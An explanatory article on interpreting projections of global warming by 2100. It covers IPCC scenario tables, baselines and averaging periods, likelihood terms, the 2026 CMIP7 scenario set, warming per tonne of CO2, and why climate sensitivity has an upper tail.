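# Warming by 2100: how to read climate scenario ranges, central estimates and tails

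## What does a projection of warming by 2100 state?

Climate projections estimate how much warmer the Earth's surface would be at a future date if greenhouse gas emissions followed a given path. Most of the figures people quote for 2100 originate with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC publishes projections for a handful of possible emissions paths, with a central figure and a range for each. A headline has room for only one of these numbers, so how readers understand it depends heavily on the verb that introduces it.

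A projection of warming by 2100 states how much the world would warm if emissions followed a particular path. For example, "warming could reach 4.4°C by 2100" uses the figure the IPCC calculated in 2021 for a world with very high emissions. That figure would be just as correct if nobody thought such a world at all likely. "We expect about 2.7°C by 2100" is a claim about the warming that will actually happen, so it depends on a view of future coal, oil and gas use as well as on physics. Because 2.7°C is also the IPCC's figure for an intermediate emissions path, a speaker can switch from "on this path" to "we expect" without changing the number.

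### From emissions to temperature

A projection is the end of a chain of four quantities: emissions, concentrations, forcing and temperature. Different groups of researchers model different links.

Projected emissions come from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and land use. Modellers enter assumptions about population, income, technology costs and climate policy, and the models calculate yearly emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2), methane and other substances, along with changes in land use. The result is an emissions scenario, an internally consistent account of future emissions with no probability attached.

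Land and ocean have taken up about 56% of the CO2 that people emitted each year over the past six decades, according to Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, the summary of the IPCC's latest assessment of the physical science. The rest stays in the air and raises the concentration. Higher concentrations change the Earth's energy balance, and this change, called radiative forcing, is measured in watts per square metre. The surface then warms until the planet again loses as much energy to space as it receives. This takes a long time because the ocean absorbs so much heat.

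Earth system models simulate the air, ocean, land and ice in three dimensions, and often the carbon cycle as well. They need so much computing time that modelling groups can run only a few scenarios. Simple climate models reduce the physics to a small set of equations for global averages. One of them, FaIR, is fast enough for researchers to run hundreds of times per scenario with different settings.

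The point where one group hands over to the next affects the spread of the results. In earlier rounds of coordinated model runs, every Earth system model received the same CO2 concentrations for a given scenario, so the results left out uncertainty about how much CO2 the land and ocean would absorb. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the design of the newest seven scenarios and ask modelling groups to start from CO2 emissions wherever their models allow it. The models still receive methane and nitrous oxide as concentrations.

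They also asked the integrated assessment teams to leave out any damage that warming does to farming, energy use or economic growth, because researchers who study impacts use the same scenarios as inputs and would otherwise count the damage twice. As a result, even in a scenario with more than 3°C of warming, the economy grows as though the warming did no harm.

Observations can supply present-day values for every link from emissions to warming. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put CO2 emissions in 2024 at 38.6 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and industry and 4.6 billion from land use. The concentration of CO2 reached 425.6 parts per million in 2025, up 15.6 since 2019. The IPCC estimates that human-caused forcing was 2.72 watts per square metre in 2019. Human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025.

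### The IPCC's 2021 table

Allan and colleagues ran five scenarios through this chain. The table gives the warming they projected for 2081–2100, in degrees above the 1850–1900 average. In a scenario name such as SSP2-4.5, the first number identifies a socio-economic storyline and the second is the approximate forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre.

| Scenario | Emissions | Central estimate, 2081–2100 | 5–95% range ("very likely") |
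|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Very low; net-zero CO2 around 2050 | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| SSP1-2.6 | Low; net-zero CO2 after 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| SSP2-4.5 | Intermediate; CO2 near current levels until mid-century | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | High; CO2 roughly doubles by 2100 | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Very high; CO2 roughly doubles by 2050 | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

The middle row means roughly that if emissions follow the intermediate scenario, the global surface temperature averaged over 2081–2100 has an even chance of being more than 2.7°C above its 1850–1900 average. There is a 90% chance that the warming is between 2.1°C and 3.5°C, and about a 5% chance each that it is lower or higher.

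Most quotations of the table leave out the condition that emissions follow a given scenario. The 90% probability applies only to how the climate responds to those emissions, and the IPCC states that it did not assess how likely any of the scenarios is. To get the ranges, it combined climate model output with observed past warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of CO2. It had not done this in earlier reports, and did so partly because many of the newest models were more sensitive than the other evidence supported.

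The same projections also cover earlier periods. For 2021–2040, the central estimate is 1.5°C in four scenarios and 1.6°C in the fifth. For 2041–2060, the central estimates range from 1.6°C to 2.4°C. The choice of scenario, which matters so much for 2100, therefore makes very little difference to projected warming over the next couple of decades.

These figures will stand until the IPCC's next assessment, and governments disagree about when that should be. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under consideration after an October meeting in Addis Ababa. All four put the physical-science report in April or May 2028 and the other two main reports between July 2028 and July 2029. *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that governments met again online in December, agreed a budget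 for 2027 and again postponed a decision on the timetable. A synthesis of all the reports should follow by late 2029, according to the schedule announced by the IPCC (2025).

### Above what, and averaged over which years?

Warming is a difference, so its size depends on the starting point. The IPCC starts from 1850–1900, the earliest period with enough observations across the globe, and treats it as an approximation of the pre-industrial climate. Measuring from 1995–2014 instead lowers the figure by 0.85°C, so the intermediate scenario's 2.7°C becomes about 1.9°C for the same future. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007) measured from 1980–1999 and gave a central figure of 4.0°C for its highest scenario. Much of the gap between that figure and the 4.4°C projected in 2021 may come from the later baseline. Figures can also change when the baseline stays the same. Better temperature records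 raised the estimate of past warming by about 0.1°C between the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments, with no extra physical warming.

The choice of averaging period can change a warming projection by half a degree. A twenty-year mean smooths out natural swings, which can push a single year about 0.25°C above or below the trend. This is why one year above 1.5°C does not mean that warming has reached 1.5°C in the IPCC's sense. But the mean for 2081–2100 is centred on about 2090, and on a steep path the year 2100 is a good deal warmer. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather ran SSP5-8.5 through the FaIR model and got 4.2°C for 2081–2100 but 4.7°C for 2100 itself (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*).

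Figures for present warming have the same problem on a smaller scale. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025 and was 1.37°C in 2025. The decade's average is centred on the end of 2020, four and a half years before the middle of 2025. At the current rate of 0.27°C per decade, warming over those four and a half years accounts for nearly all of the difference.

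### Medians, percentiles and "very likely"

Hausfather ran each scenario through FaIR 841 times, each time with different plausible settings for how the climate responds. If the results are ordered from coolest to warmest, the 421st is the median, or central estimate, because half the runs are cooler and half are warmer. The 5–95% range extends from the 5th percentile, roughly the 42nd result, to the 95th percentile, roughly the 799th. For the newest Medium scenario, in which the climate policies of 2025 continue, the median for 2100 is 2.9°C and the 5–95% range is 2.2–3.9°C.

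The IPCC defines its likelihood terms as probabilities. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The very likely range for a quantity is therefore wider than its likely range. For climate sensitivity, the likely range is 2.5–4°C and the very likely range is 2–5°C.

Two ranges are comparable only if they have the same probability. The IPCC's 2007 report gave *likely* ranges, and the one for its highest scenario ran from 2.4°C to 6.4°C, a width of four degrees. The *very likely* range for SSP5-8.5 in the 2021 report is only 2.4 degrees wide, even though it should be more likely to contain the actual warming. The two scenarios differ, but better evidence on climate sensitivity probably explains much of the narrowing. The 2007 report advised against comparing the lowest and highest values of its ranges with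 the single range in the 2001 report, because the two reports used different methods.

"Warming could reach 4.4°C" is also ambiguous because 4.4°C can be a median or a 95th percentile. In the 2021 table, it is the median for the highest scenario, so warming has even odds of exceeding it if emissions are very high. In Hausfather's results for the newest set of scenarios, it is the 95th percentile for the highest scenario, whose median is 3.3°C, so warming has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding it if emissions are high, though lower than in the 2021 scenario. The *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates the model runs, says warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new top scenario. Here too, "could" refers to an outcome well above the median.

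### Warming per tonne

A reader can roughly check almost any projection without following every step of the chain, because the warming that CO2 causes rises nearly in a straight line with the total amount ever emitted. Researchers call the warming per tonne the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45°C for each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C. At the current rate of about 43 billion tonnes a year, the world emits 1,000 billion tonnes in roughly 23 years.

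The Medium scenario has 2,814 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100. Adding its warming to the present level gives

1.37°C + (2.814 × 0.45°C) ≈ 2.6°C.

Hausfather's median for that scenario is 2.9°C, so the shortcut falls short by about 0.3°C. (The sum also counts the emissions of 2024 and 2025 twice, since they already contributed to the 1.37°C, but this is worth only 0.04°C.)

Most of the remainder probably comes from substances other than CO2. The present 1.37°C already includes their effect so far, so only future changes in them can add warming. Methane and nitrous oxide can add warming directly. Aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, cool the planet, and countries remove some of that cooling as they clean up their air. Allan and colleagues found that changes in methane, aerosols and ozone-forming gases add up to a net warming in all five of the 2021 scenarios.

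A gap of 0.3°C is also small compared with the uncertainty in the slope, whose likely range gives results from 2.1°C to 3.1°C. The shortcut is least reliable for scenarios in which people remove more CO2 than they emit, because there is little evidence that the straight-line relationship holds when cumulative emissions fall.

### Projection and forecast

All the figures so far are projections: each is the warming to expect *if* a named scenario comes true. A forecast is a statement of how much warming to expect, full stop, and it has to weigh the possible emissions paths as well. In symbols, with *T* for warming and *s* for an emissions path,

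P(*T*) = Σ P(*T* | *s*) × P(*s*).

The first factor on the right is the probability of each level of warming given a path. Climate models supply this probability, and each row of the IPCC table summarizes it for one path. The second factor is the probability of the path itself, which a forecast needs however good the climate models are. The IPCC left out the probabilities of paths in 2021. Van Vuuren and colleagues also leave them out, because they say estimating them takes subjective judgements that researchers do not widely share.

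Hausfather warns against treating the Medium scenario as a forecast, even though it rests on policies already in force. Governments have tended to strengthen their climate policies over the past two decades, though some, like the United States under Donald Trump, have weakened them. The projection of 2.9°C applies only if emissions follow the Medium path, so it is not wrong if they leave that path in either direction. A forecast of 2.9°C has no such condition and would be wrong if warming turned out differently.

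## How are emissions scenarios chosen, and what does their range cover?

Committees of researchers pick the handful of emissions scenarios that the IPCC uses, choosing paths that differ enough from one another to be worth simulating. They did not choose any of these scenarios, including the Medium one, for being likely. The distance between the highest and lowest paths depends largely on what each committee wanted to explore.

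### A small set on a computing budget

Limited computing capacity keeps the number of scenarios small. Van Vuuren and colleagues want every Earth system model to run their seven scenarios from 2025 to 2150. Ideally, each modelling group runs every scenario at least five times from slightly different starting conditions, to separate the effect of emissions from natural swings in the climate. That comes to about 4,400 simulated years per model, not counting the extra runs to 2500. In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt lists many other scenarios worth running, such as ones that follow a specific policy or change only one factor at a time, but there is not enough computing capacity for them.

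Because each set has only a few scenarios, including two that give almost the same warming can add little. For the previous set, researchers proposed gaps of 0.25–0.3°C between neighbouring scenarios so that the results would be distinguishable. The set before that had four scenarios about 2 watts per square metre apart. Its designers wanted an even number so that there would be no obvious middle scenario.

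Choosing a set of scenarios by judgment is sensible for planning experiments, but the set is a poor basis for estimating probabilities. If researchers could draw futures at random according to their likelihood, the share of draws above 3°C would estimate the chance of passing 3°C. In a chosen set, that share reflects only which scenarios were chosen. Much larger collections of published scenarios have the same problem, and the IPCC warned in 2000 that their percentiles did not imply probabilities. Many studies had used an earlier IPCC scenario, IS92a, as their reference, so values near it may have been common for that reason alone.

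### Four generations

Modelling groups around the world use the scenarios in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), for which they run a shared set of experiments every six or seven years. Four generations of scenarios have appeared since 2000, built under different rules.

The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contained 40 scenarios, usually called the SRES scenarios after the report's initials. Six modelling teams produced them by putting numbers to four storylines about population, the economy and technology. World population in 2100 is about 7 billion in some of the scenarios and 15 billion in others. The report's terms of reference ruled out new climate policy, so none of the scenarios assumes that countries meet even the targets of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The report also left out outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. Its technical summary told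 users not to construct a central "best-estimate" scenario from the 40.

The IPCC then left scenario development to the wider research community, which published four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) in 2011. Climate modellers needed greenhouse gas concentrations quickly, so the researchers supplied those first and left the social and economic storylines for later. They selected the four pathways from existing studies to span the published range of radiative forcing. They included the highest, RCP8.5, because the literature contained scenarios that high, whether or not they thought it likely.

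The storylines came later, as the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), and between 2015 and 2017 researchers finalised the scenarios built on them. The IPCC's 2021 table uses five of these, some of which were still baselines with no climate policy. Their historical data ended in 2015, so several years that the scenarios treated as the future had already passed when the IPCC published its results.

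The newest set of scenarios, for the seventh phase of CMIP (CMIP7), began with a workshop in June 2023. About 80 people from around the world then reviewed drafts. The design was published in April 2026, and the emissions data followed in September. Hausfather points out that the set includes no scenario without climate policy. Its designers started from the policies now in force and explored what would happen if governments strengthened them, weakened them or kept them unchanged.

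The RCPs had to cover the range of scenarios researchers had published, but the CMIP7 scenarios have to cover the range their designers consider plausible.

### The seven scenarios of 2026

The design rules in this table come from Van Vuuren and colleagues. The other columns come from Hausfather, who ran the released emissions through the FaIR climate model. CO2 totals are net, in billions of tonnes, and warming is relative to 1850–1900.

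| Scenario | Design rule | CO2, 2024–2100 | Median warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible if governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall to net-zero CO2 in 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Current policies, frozen as of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
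| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net-zero CO2 in 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Likely to stay below 2°C, without returning to 1.5°C this century | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | 1.5°C in 2100 after a larger overshoot | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | 1.5°C in 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The scenarios' median estimates of warming by 2100 range from 1.6°C to 3.3°C. Including the climate uncertainty within each scenario widens the range to 1.1–4.4°C. Both are scenario ranges, so a reader needs to know which one a source is reporting.

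The Very Low and Low-to-Negative scenarios end at 1.6°C and 1.7°C, slightly above their 1.5°C target. The designers used temperature levels only as a guide, and Earth system models will produce separate estimates. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* (2026) gives about 3.5°C for High, but that estimate dates from the design phase, before the final emissions were available.

The High scenario describes a world where international cooperation breaks down, countries turn to domestic fossil fuels and renewable energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because materials are scarce. Emissions reach 55 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100, more than a quarter above today's. Van Vuuren and colleagues say this is not "business as usual". Modelling teams tried several storylines, and two very different ones led to similar emissions: rapid growth driven by fossil fuels (SSP5) and rivalry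 between regions (SSP3). The designers chose SSP3 mainly for its interest to research on impacts, since such a divided world would find it harder to adapt, rather than for its likelihood.

The name Medium is slightly misleading, because the scenario has the second-highest total emissions and median warming of the seven. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that it "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". It is a benchmark against which researchers can measure the effect of stronger or weaker policy.

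Averaging the seven scenarios would not produce a best guess. The mean of their medians is 2.3°C, but the designers included three low scenarios to study the goals of the Paris Agreement in detail. Dropping Very Low would raise the mean to about 2.5°C without any change in the outlook for warming.

Some scenarios were chosen more for the path they follow than for their warming in 2100. High-to-Low and Medium end the century only 0.1°C apart, but in High-to-Low net CO2 emissions have fallen to about zero by then, while in Medium the world still emits 34 billion tonnes a year and the temperature keeps rising. High-to-Low lets modellers study what happens after a long delay in cutting emissions, including how much of the warming people could later reverse. Similarly, Very Low peaks at around 1.8°C and relies less on removing CO2 from the air, while Low-to-Negative peaks higher and then relies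 on removal on an enormous scale.

Seven different integrated assessment models produced the seven scenarios. For each scenario, the designers asked several teams for versions and picked a single "marker" run to pass on to the climate modellers. The gap between two scenarios may therefore come partly from differences between the integrated assessment models as well as from the policies. The markers are only illustrations, because many other combinations of population, income and technology could lead to similar emissions.

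### What counts as plausible

Three of the design rules above depend on the word "plausible", directly or through the limits they set. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", but they set no numerical threshold. A scenario is implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for the purposes of the exercise. "Plausible" is a much weaker standard than "likely", which would require a relatively high probability given current trends.

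They accept that plausibility is a subjective judgement and suggest ways to make it more rigorous. A plausible outcome should follow from a chain of causes that fits what researchers know about nature and society. For scenarios with strong climate policy, they draw on feasibility research, which considers whether geology, technology, economics and politics would allow the changes. In the Very Low scenario, for example, emissions can fall no faster before 2030 than stated policy goals and technology trends allow. After that, the scenario assumes that governments cut emissions as fast as the technology permits.

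The High and Very Low scenarios have to be near the limits of what is plausible because their designers wanted the highest and lowest emissions possible. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect people to judge these two scenarios less likely than the ones in between.

Scenarios at both ends of the range look difficult to achieve. The High scenario uses considerably more fossil fuel than estimated reserves, the known deposits that companies could extract at today's prices and with today's technology. It uses less than estimated total resources, which include undiscovered and currently uneconomic deposits, so better technology or higher prices might make it possible. Hausfather calculates that the world would store about 1,750 billion tonnes of CO2 underground by 2150 in the Low-to-Negative scenario. That is above a recent estimate of the prudent limit, 1,460 billion tonnes, but within the estimate's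 uncertainty.

Experts interpret the same figures differently. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy researcher and prominent critic of RCP8.5, argued in a comment on Gavin Schmidt's article that the High scenario still depends on what he considers a flawed "return to coal" theory. The scenario's designers defend it by citing the estimate of total resources. No measurement can settle the dispute, because it depends on what people will find worth digging up in the 2080s.

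The plausibility of the High scenario is also conditional, because its designers judged it without counting the economic harm from warming. This omission matters most for High because it has the most warming.

The range covers the emissions paths that one group of researchers, after wide consultation, considered worth taking seriously in the mid-2020s. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that "there might be potential futures outside the ScenarioMIP scenario range" (ScenarioMIP is the project within CMIP that designs the scenarios).

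### Four top scenarios in one climate model

Generations of scenarios are hard to compare using the IPCC's own figures because the baselines, periods and climate models changed along with the emissions. Hausfather removed those differences by running the highest scenario of each generation through the same version of the FaIR climate model.

| Generation | Highest scenario | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
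|---|---|---|---|
| SRES (2000) | A1FI | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP (2011) | RCP8.5 | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP (2017) | SSP5-8.5 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| CMIP7 (2026) | High | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

(Hausfather's article also gives 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5, but the difference is too small to matter here.) RCP8.5 produces the most warming even though it has less CO2 than SSP5-8.5, because it has considerably more methane and nitrous oxide.

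The top of the range stayed roughly the same for three generations of scenarios, then fell by 1.3°C. Every row uses the same climate model, so the drop comes from lower emissions, not from new knowledge about how the climate responds. From 2024 to 2100, the world emits about 7,600 billion tonnes of CO2 in SSP5-8.5 and half as much in the High scenario.

The designers lowered the top of the emissions range because, according to Van Vuuren and colleagues, the emissions of SSP5-8.5 have become implausible given the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Utrecht University also reports that actual emissions have largely followed the middle scenarios. The highest scenario becomes harder to reach with each year that emissions stay on that path.

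SSP5-8.5, the old upper scenario, may always have been too high as a guide to what would happen. Hausfather compares it with today's Medium scenario and estimates that progress in cutting emissions accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C between them, while the other 1.0°C reflects how unlikely SSP5-8.5 was to begin with. On this estimate, attributing the whole drop to climate policy overstates its effect more than twofold.

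The low end of the range rose for a less welcome reason. In SSP1-1.9, the lowest scenario in the previous set, global emissions began to fall rapidly in 2020, but actual emissions did not. The new lowest scenario, Very Low, allows about 310 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions between 2024 and 2100, compared with roughly 110 billion in SSP1-1.9. Its median warming in 2100 is only 0.1°C higher, but the set no longer includes a path that never overshoots 1.5°C.

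Together, these two revisions cut the span of the medians from 3.2°C to 1.7°C. Scientists have become more confident about which emissions paths are worth simulating, but the uncertainty in how the climate responds to a given path has not shrunk along with the span. The narrower span therefore does not mean that they are twice as sure about the climate of 2100. PBL, the Dutch environmental agency where Van Vuuren works, makes a similar point about local planning in *New Global Climate Scenarios* (2026). It considers both the lower and upper bounds of the Netherlands' existing national climate scenarios still possible and sees no reason to replace those scenarios yet.

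The range also looks narrower because it stops at 2100. According to Utrecht University, the temperature under the High scenario keeps rising after 2100 and, around 2150, reaches the level previously projected for 2100.

### Why modellers want extreme scenarios

Researchers can learn from running a high-emissions scenario even if it is very unlikely to happen, much as engineers learn from loading a beam until it breaks. Van Vuuren and colleagues want the High scenario in the set so that researchers can examine extreme weather at high warming, how close the Earth system comes to tipping points, and how far known methods of adaptation would still work.

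Strong warming also makes the climate's response easier to detect. Rainfall in a region, for instance, varies so much from year to year that a small change due to greenhouse gases can be hard to distinguish. With more warming the change grows, so researchers can measure how strongly a system responds from fewer runs. Van Vuuren and colleagues recommend more repeat runs for the low scenarios because the differences there are hard to see.

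Standard climate models do not yet fully include ice sheets, so researchers feed the output of those models into separate ice-sheet models. One international comparison used RCP8.5 and the lowest pathway, RCP2.6, to bracket the possibilities. Even under RCP8.5, all the ice-sheet models simulated slower melting in Greenland than was already occurring. Schmidt concludes that where ice models respond too weakly, a forcing that is too strong might give the more likely outcome. That is a fair reason to run the models under RCP8.5, but it relies on one error offsetting another and is not evidence that emissions will be high.

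Modellers also need some simulations to reach high levels of warming. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC described worlds at 2°C, 3°C and 4°C of warming by averaging the models at the point where each reached that temperature. This works only if enough models reach it, and Schmidt says that for 3°C and 4°C only SSP5-8.5 made this possible in practice. The new scenarios will make it harder, since median warming under High is 3.3°C in 2100. Running the models on to 2150 should help, because about 60% of Hausfather's runs of High pass 4°C by then.

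Emulators also depend on extreme scenarios. These programs learn from Earth system model output and then imitate it using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that emulators need training data from a wide range of scenarios. Emulators are weakest for paths on which warming peaks and then declines, because Earth system models have rarely simulated such paths. The overshoot scenarios should help to fill that gap, even if the world never follows one.

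Despite the criticism of RCP8.5, Pielke agrees that extreme scenarios have many legitimate scientific uses. The dispute is over treating them as predictions, which Schmidt complains that banks and consultants do. A simulation of a 4°C world can still be useful even if the emissions behind it no longer look plausible, since lower emissions could produce similar warming if the climate proved more sensitive or if the land and ocean absorbed less CO2.

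## Why does one scenario give a spread of warming outcomes?

Hausfather's 841 FaIR runs of the Medium scenario all use the same emissions, yet their 5–95% range for warming by 2100 is 1.7°C wide, the same as the gap between the medians of the lowest and highest scenarios in the set. Knowing future emissions exactly would remove the uncertainty about which scenario to use, but it would not narrow the range within that scenario.

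One scenario gives a spread of warming outcomes because researchers know only roughly how strongly the climate amplifies an initial warming, how fast the ocean takes up heat, how much aerosols now cool the planet, and how much CO2 the land and ocean will keep absorbing. Natural swings in the climate add a little to the spread.

### Climate sensitivity and its feedbacks

Doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the surface by about 1.2°C if nothing else in the climate responded. Other parts of the climate do respond, and these responses are called feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Melting ice uncovers darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, but their net effect is hard to work out because they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. The IPCC considers clouds the most uncertain feedback, though it has become more confident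 that changes in clouds add to warming overall.

With the feedbacks included, Allan and colleagues put climate sensitivity at 3°C, two and a half times the direct effect. They have high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range (2–5°C) but only medium confidence in the upper end. The IPCC drew on four kinds of evidence: physical understanding of each feedback, the instrumental record, traces of past climates, and "emergent constraints", which are relationships across climate models between sensitivity and something scientists can observe today. In 2013, the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C and no best estimate. Eight years later, it narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, half the previous width.

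### Why the range leans upward

The very likely range extends one degree below the best estimate and two degrees above it. Much of this lopsidedness follows from the arithmetic of feedbacks. Suppose each degree of warming sets off changes that add a further fraction *f* of a degree. The initial 1.2°C then adds 1.2 × *f*, which adds 1.2 × *f*², and so on. The total is

warming = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*).

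If *f* is 0.6, the series 1.2 + 0.72 + 0.43 + … adds up to 3.0°C. The table shows the total as *f* changes in equal steps of 0.13.

| Total feedback, *f* | Warming from doubled CO2 |
|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.8°C |
| 0.47 | 2.3°C |
| 0.60 | 3.0°C |
| 0.73 | 4.4°C |
| 0.86 | 8.6°C |

Lowering *f* by one step from 0.60 reduces the estimated warming by 0.7°C, while raising it by one step adds 1.4°C. The denominator shrinks as *f* approaches 1, so the same error in *f* changes the estimate by a larger amount. At *f* = 1 the formula breaks down, because every degree of warming would cause another full degree.

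In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) used this formula to explain why so many estimates of sensitivity have a long upper tail. The step of 0.13 is realistic because it is the standard deviation they took from one set of climate models, in which total feedback averaged 0.62. Clouds contributed 0.22 of that average, but their standard deviation was 0.12, compared with 0.04 for water vapour (combined with a related change in how temperature falls with height) and 0.02 for ice and snow. If the errors in these three feedbacks are independent, clouds account for nearly nine-tenths of the variance.

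Roe and Baker assumed that errors in *f* follow a normal distribution and calculated the resulting distribution of sensitivity, which fitted published estimates that other researchers had reached by quite different methods. They also checked whether the feedbacks might weaken enough with warming to remove the skew. The two effects they examined lowered *f* by only 0.01–0.02, about 1/25 of the change needed to remove the skew completely.

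Roe and Baker (2007) chose a normal distribution for the feedback *f* for convenience and wrote that the general features of their result do not depend on it. This seems right for the lopsidedness, since any symmetrical uncertainty around a substantially positive *f* gives sensitivity a longer tail on the warm side. But the shape of the far tail does depend on the assumption. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, point out that a normal distribution cut off at *f* = 1 gives sensitivity a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. An uncertainty in *f* that leaned towards low values would also offset some of the skew. The IPCC's 2, 3 and 5°C correspond to feedbacks of about 0.40, 0.60 and 0.76. Symmetrical errors would put the upper feedback at 0.80, which gives 6°C rather than the IPCC's 5°C.

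The two papers disagree mainly about whether research can narrow the range. Roe and Baker concluded that reducing the uncertainty in *f* would do little to reduce the uncertainty in sensitivity, because the chance that sensitivity falls between 4.5°C and 8°C barely changes as knowledge of *f* improves. Hannart and colleagues confirmed that calculation: with an average *f* of 0.65, the chance stays between 18% and 20% whether the standard deviation is 0.10 or 0.20. But they argued that the chance of landing in a fixed interval is a poor measure of spread. A very narrow distribution does not reach the interval, and a very wide one lies mostly outside it. As the distribution widens, the chance therefore rises, levels off and then falls, and Roe and Baker had happened to look at the level part.

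By ordinary measures of spread, the uncertainty in sensitivity shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in *f*. In the table's formula, halving the step around *f* = 0.60 from 0.13 to 0.065 narrows the sensitivity range from 2.3–4.4°C to 2.6–3.6°C, which is less than half as wide.

Hannart and colleagues agree with Roe and Baker that small errors in estimates of feedback lead to large errors in estimates of warming. Later events support Hannart and colleagues' view that better knowledge can narrow the range. Roe and Baker expected the next IPCC report to give a similar range, and it did, but the 2021 report narrowed it substantially.

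### The ocean, aerosols and the carbon cycle

Climate sensitivity describes how much the planet would eventually warm over centuries, and that warming will not be complete by 2100. Between 2006 and 2018, the planet gained heat at 0.79 watts per square metre, according to Allan and colleagues. Human-caused forcing was 2.72 watts per square metre in 2019, so very roughly three-tenths of it was still heating the planet, and extra energy escaping to space offset the rest. The ocean took in 91% of the accumulated heat. If the ocean takes up heat quickly, the surface warms more slowly, so two climates with the same sensitivity can have different temperatures in 2100.

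Ocean heat uptake also makes the range for 2100 less lopsided than the range for sensitivity, because a highly sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature. For the Medium scenario, Hausfather's 5–95% range extends 0.7°C below the median and 1.0°C above it. In all seven scenarios, the range extends further above the median than below it, but by less than the two-to-one ratio for sensitivity.

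Aerosols make it hard to work out climate sensitivity from past warming. Allan and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases had warmed the world by 1.0–2.0°C by 2010–2019, while other human influences, mostly aerosols, had cooled it by 0.0–0.8°C. The net human-caused warming is much better known, at 0.8–1.3°C. Two worlds with the same greenhouse gas concentrations could each have warmed by 1.1°C for different reasons. In one, greenhouse gases caused 1.1°C of warming and aerosols had no effect. In the other, greenhouse gases caused 1.9°C and aerosols offset 0.8°C of it. The second world would have a more sensitive climate, so it would warm more with each further rise in CO2. It would also warm more as countries cleaned up their air, because it would lose more aerosol cooling.

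The carbon cycle affects an earlier step, which is how much of the emitted CO2 stays in the air. If warming weakened the uptake of CO2 by land and ocean from 56% of emissions to 46%, 54 of every 100 tonnes would stay in the air instead of 44, so the same emissions would raise CO2 levels by nearly a quarter more. Thawing permafrost could add emissions that are not included in any scenario's totals.

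Natural variability matters much more for next year's temperature than for the end of the century. Allan and colleagues estimate that it changed the 2010–2019 average by no more than about 0.2°C in either direction, and that it has little effect on warming over a century. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) separates the sources of uncertainty in a statistical projection for 2100. With emissions held to a single path, the standard deviation of warming was 0.3°C. When the warming per tonne of CO2 was also fixed, the standard deviation fell to about 0.17°C, mostly from year-to-year scatter. A twenty-year average would smooth out much of that scatter.

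Volcanoes add some scatter that scenarios do not include. The IPCC considers it likely that at least one large explosive eruption will occur this century, cooling the surface for one to three years. Nobody can predict when, so Hausfather used a constant average level of volcanic activity. A large eruption in 2099 would make 2100 noticeably cooler than projected, but that would not show that the projection was flawed.

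### The range of warming per tonne

The warming per tonne of CO2 combines several of these uncertainties. Jiang and colleagues explain that the IPCC estimates it from the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air and the transient climate response, which is the warming when CO2 doubles after a gradual rise. The transient response has a likely range of 1.4–2.2°C. It is smaller than climate sensitivity because the ocean is still warming when CO2 doubles.

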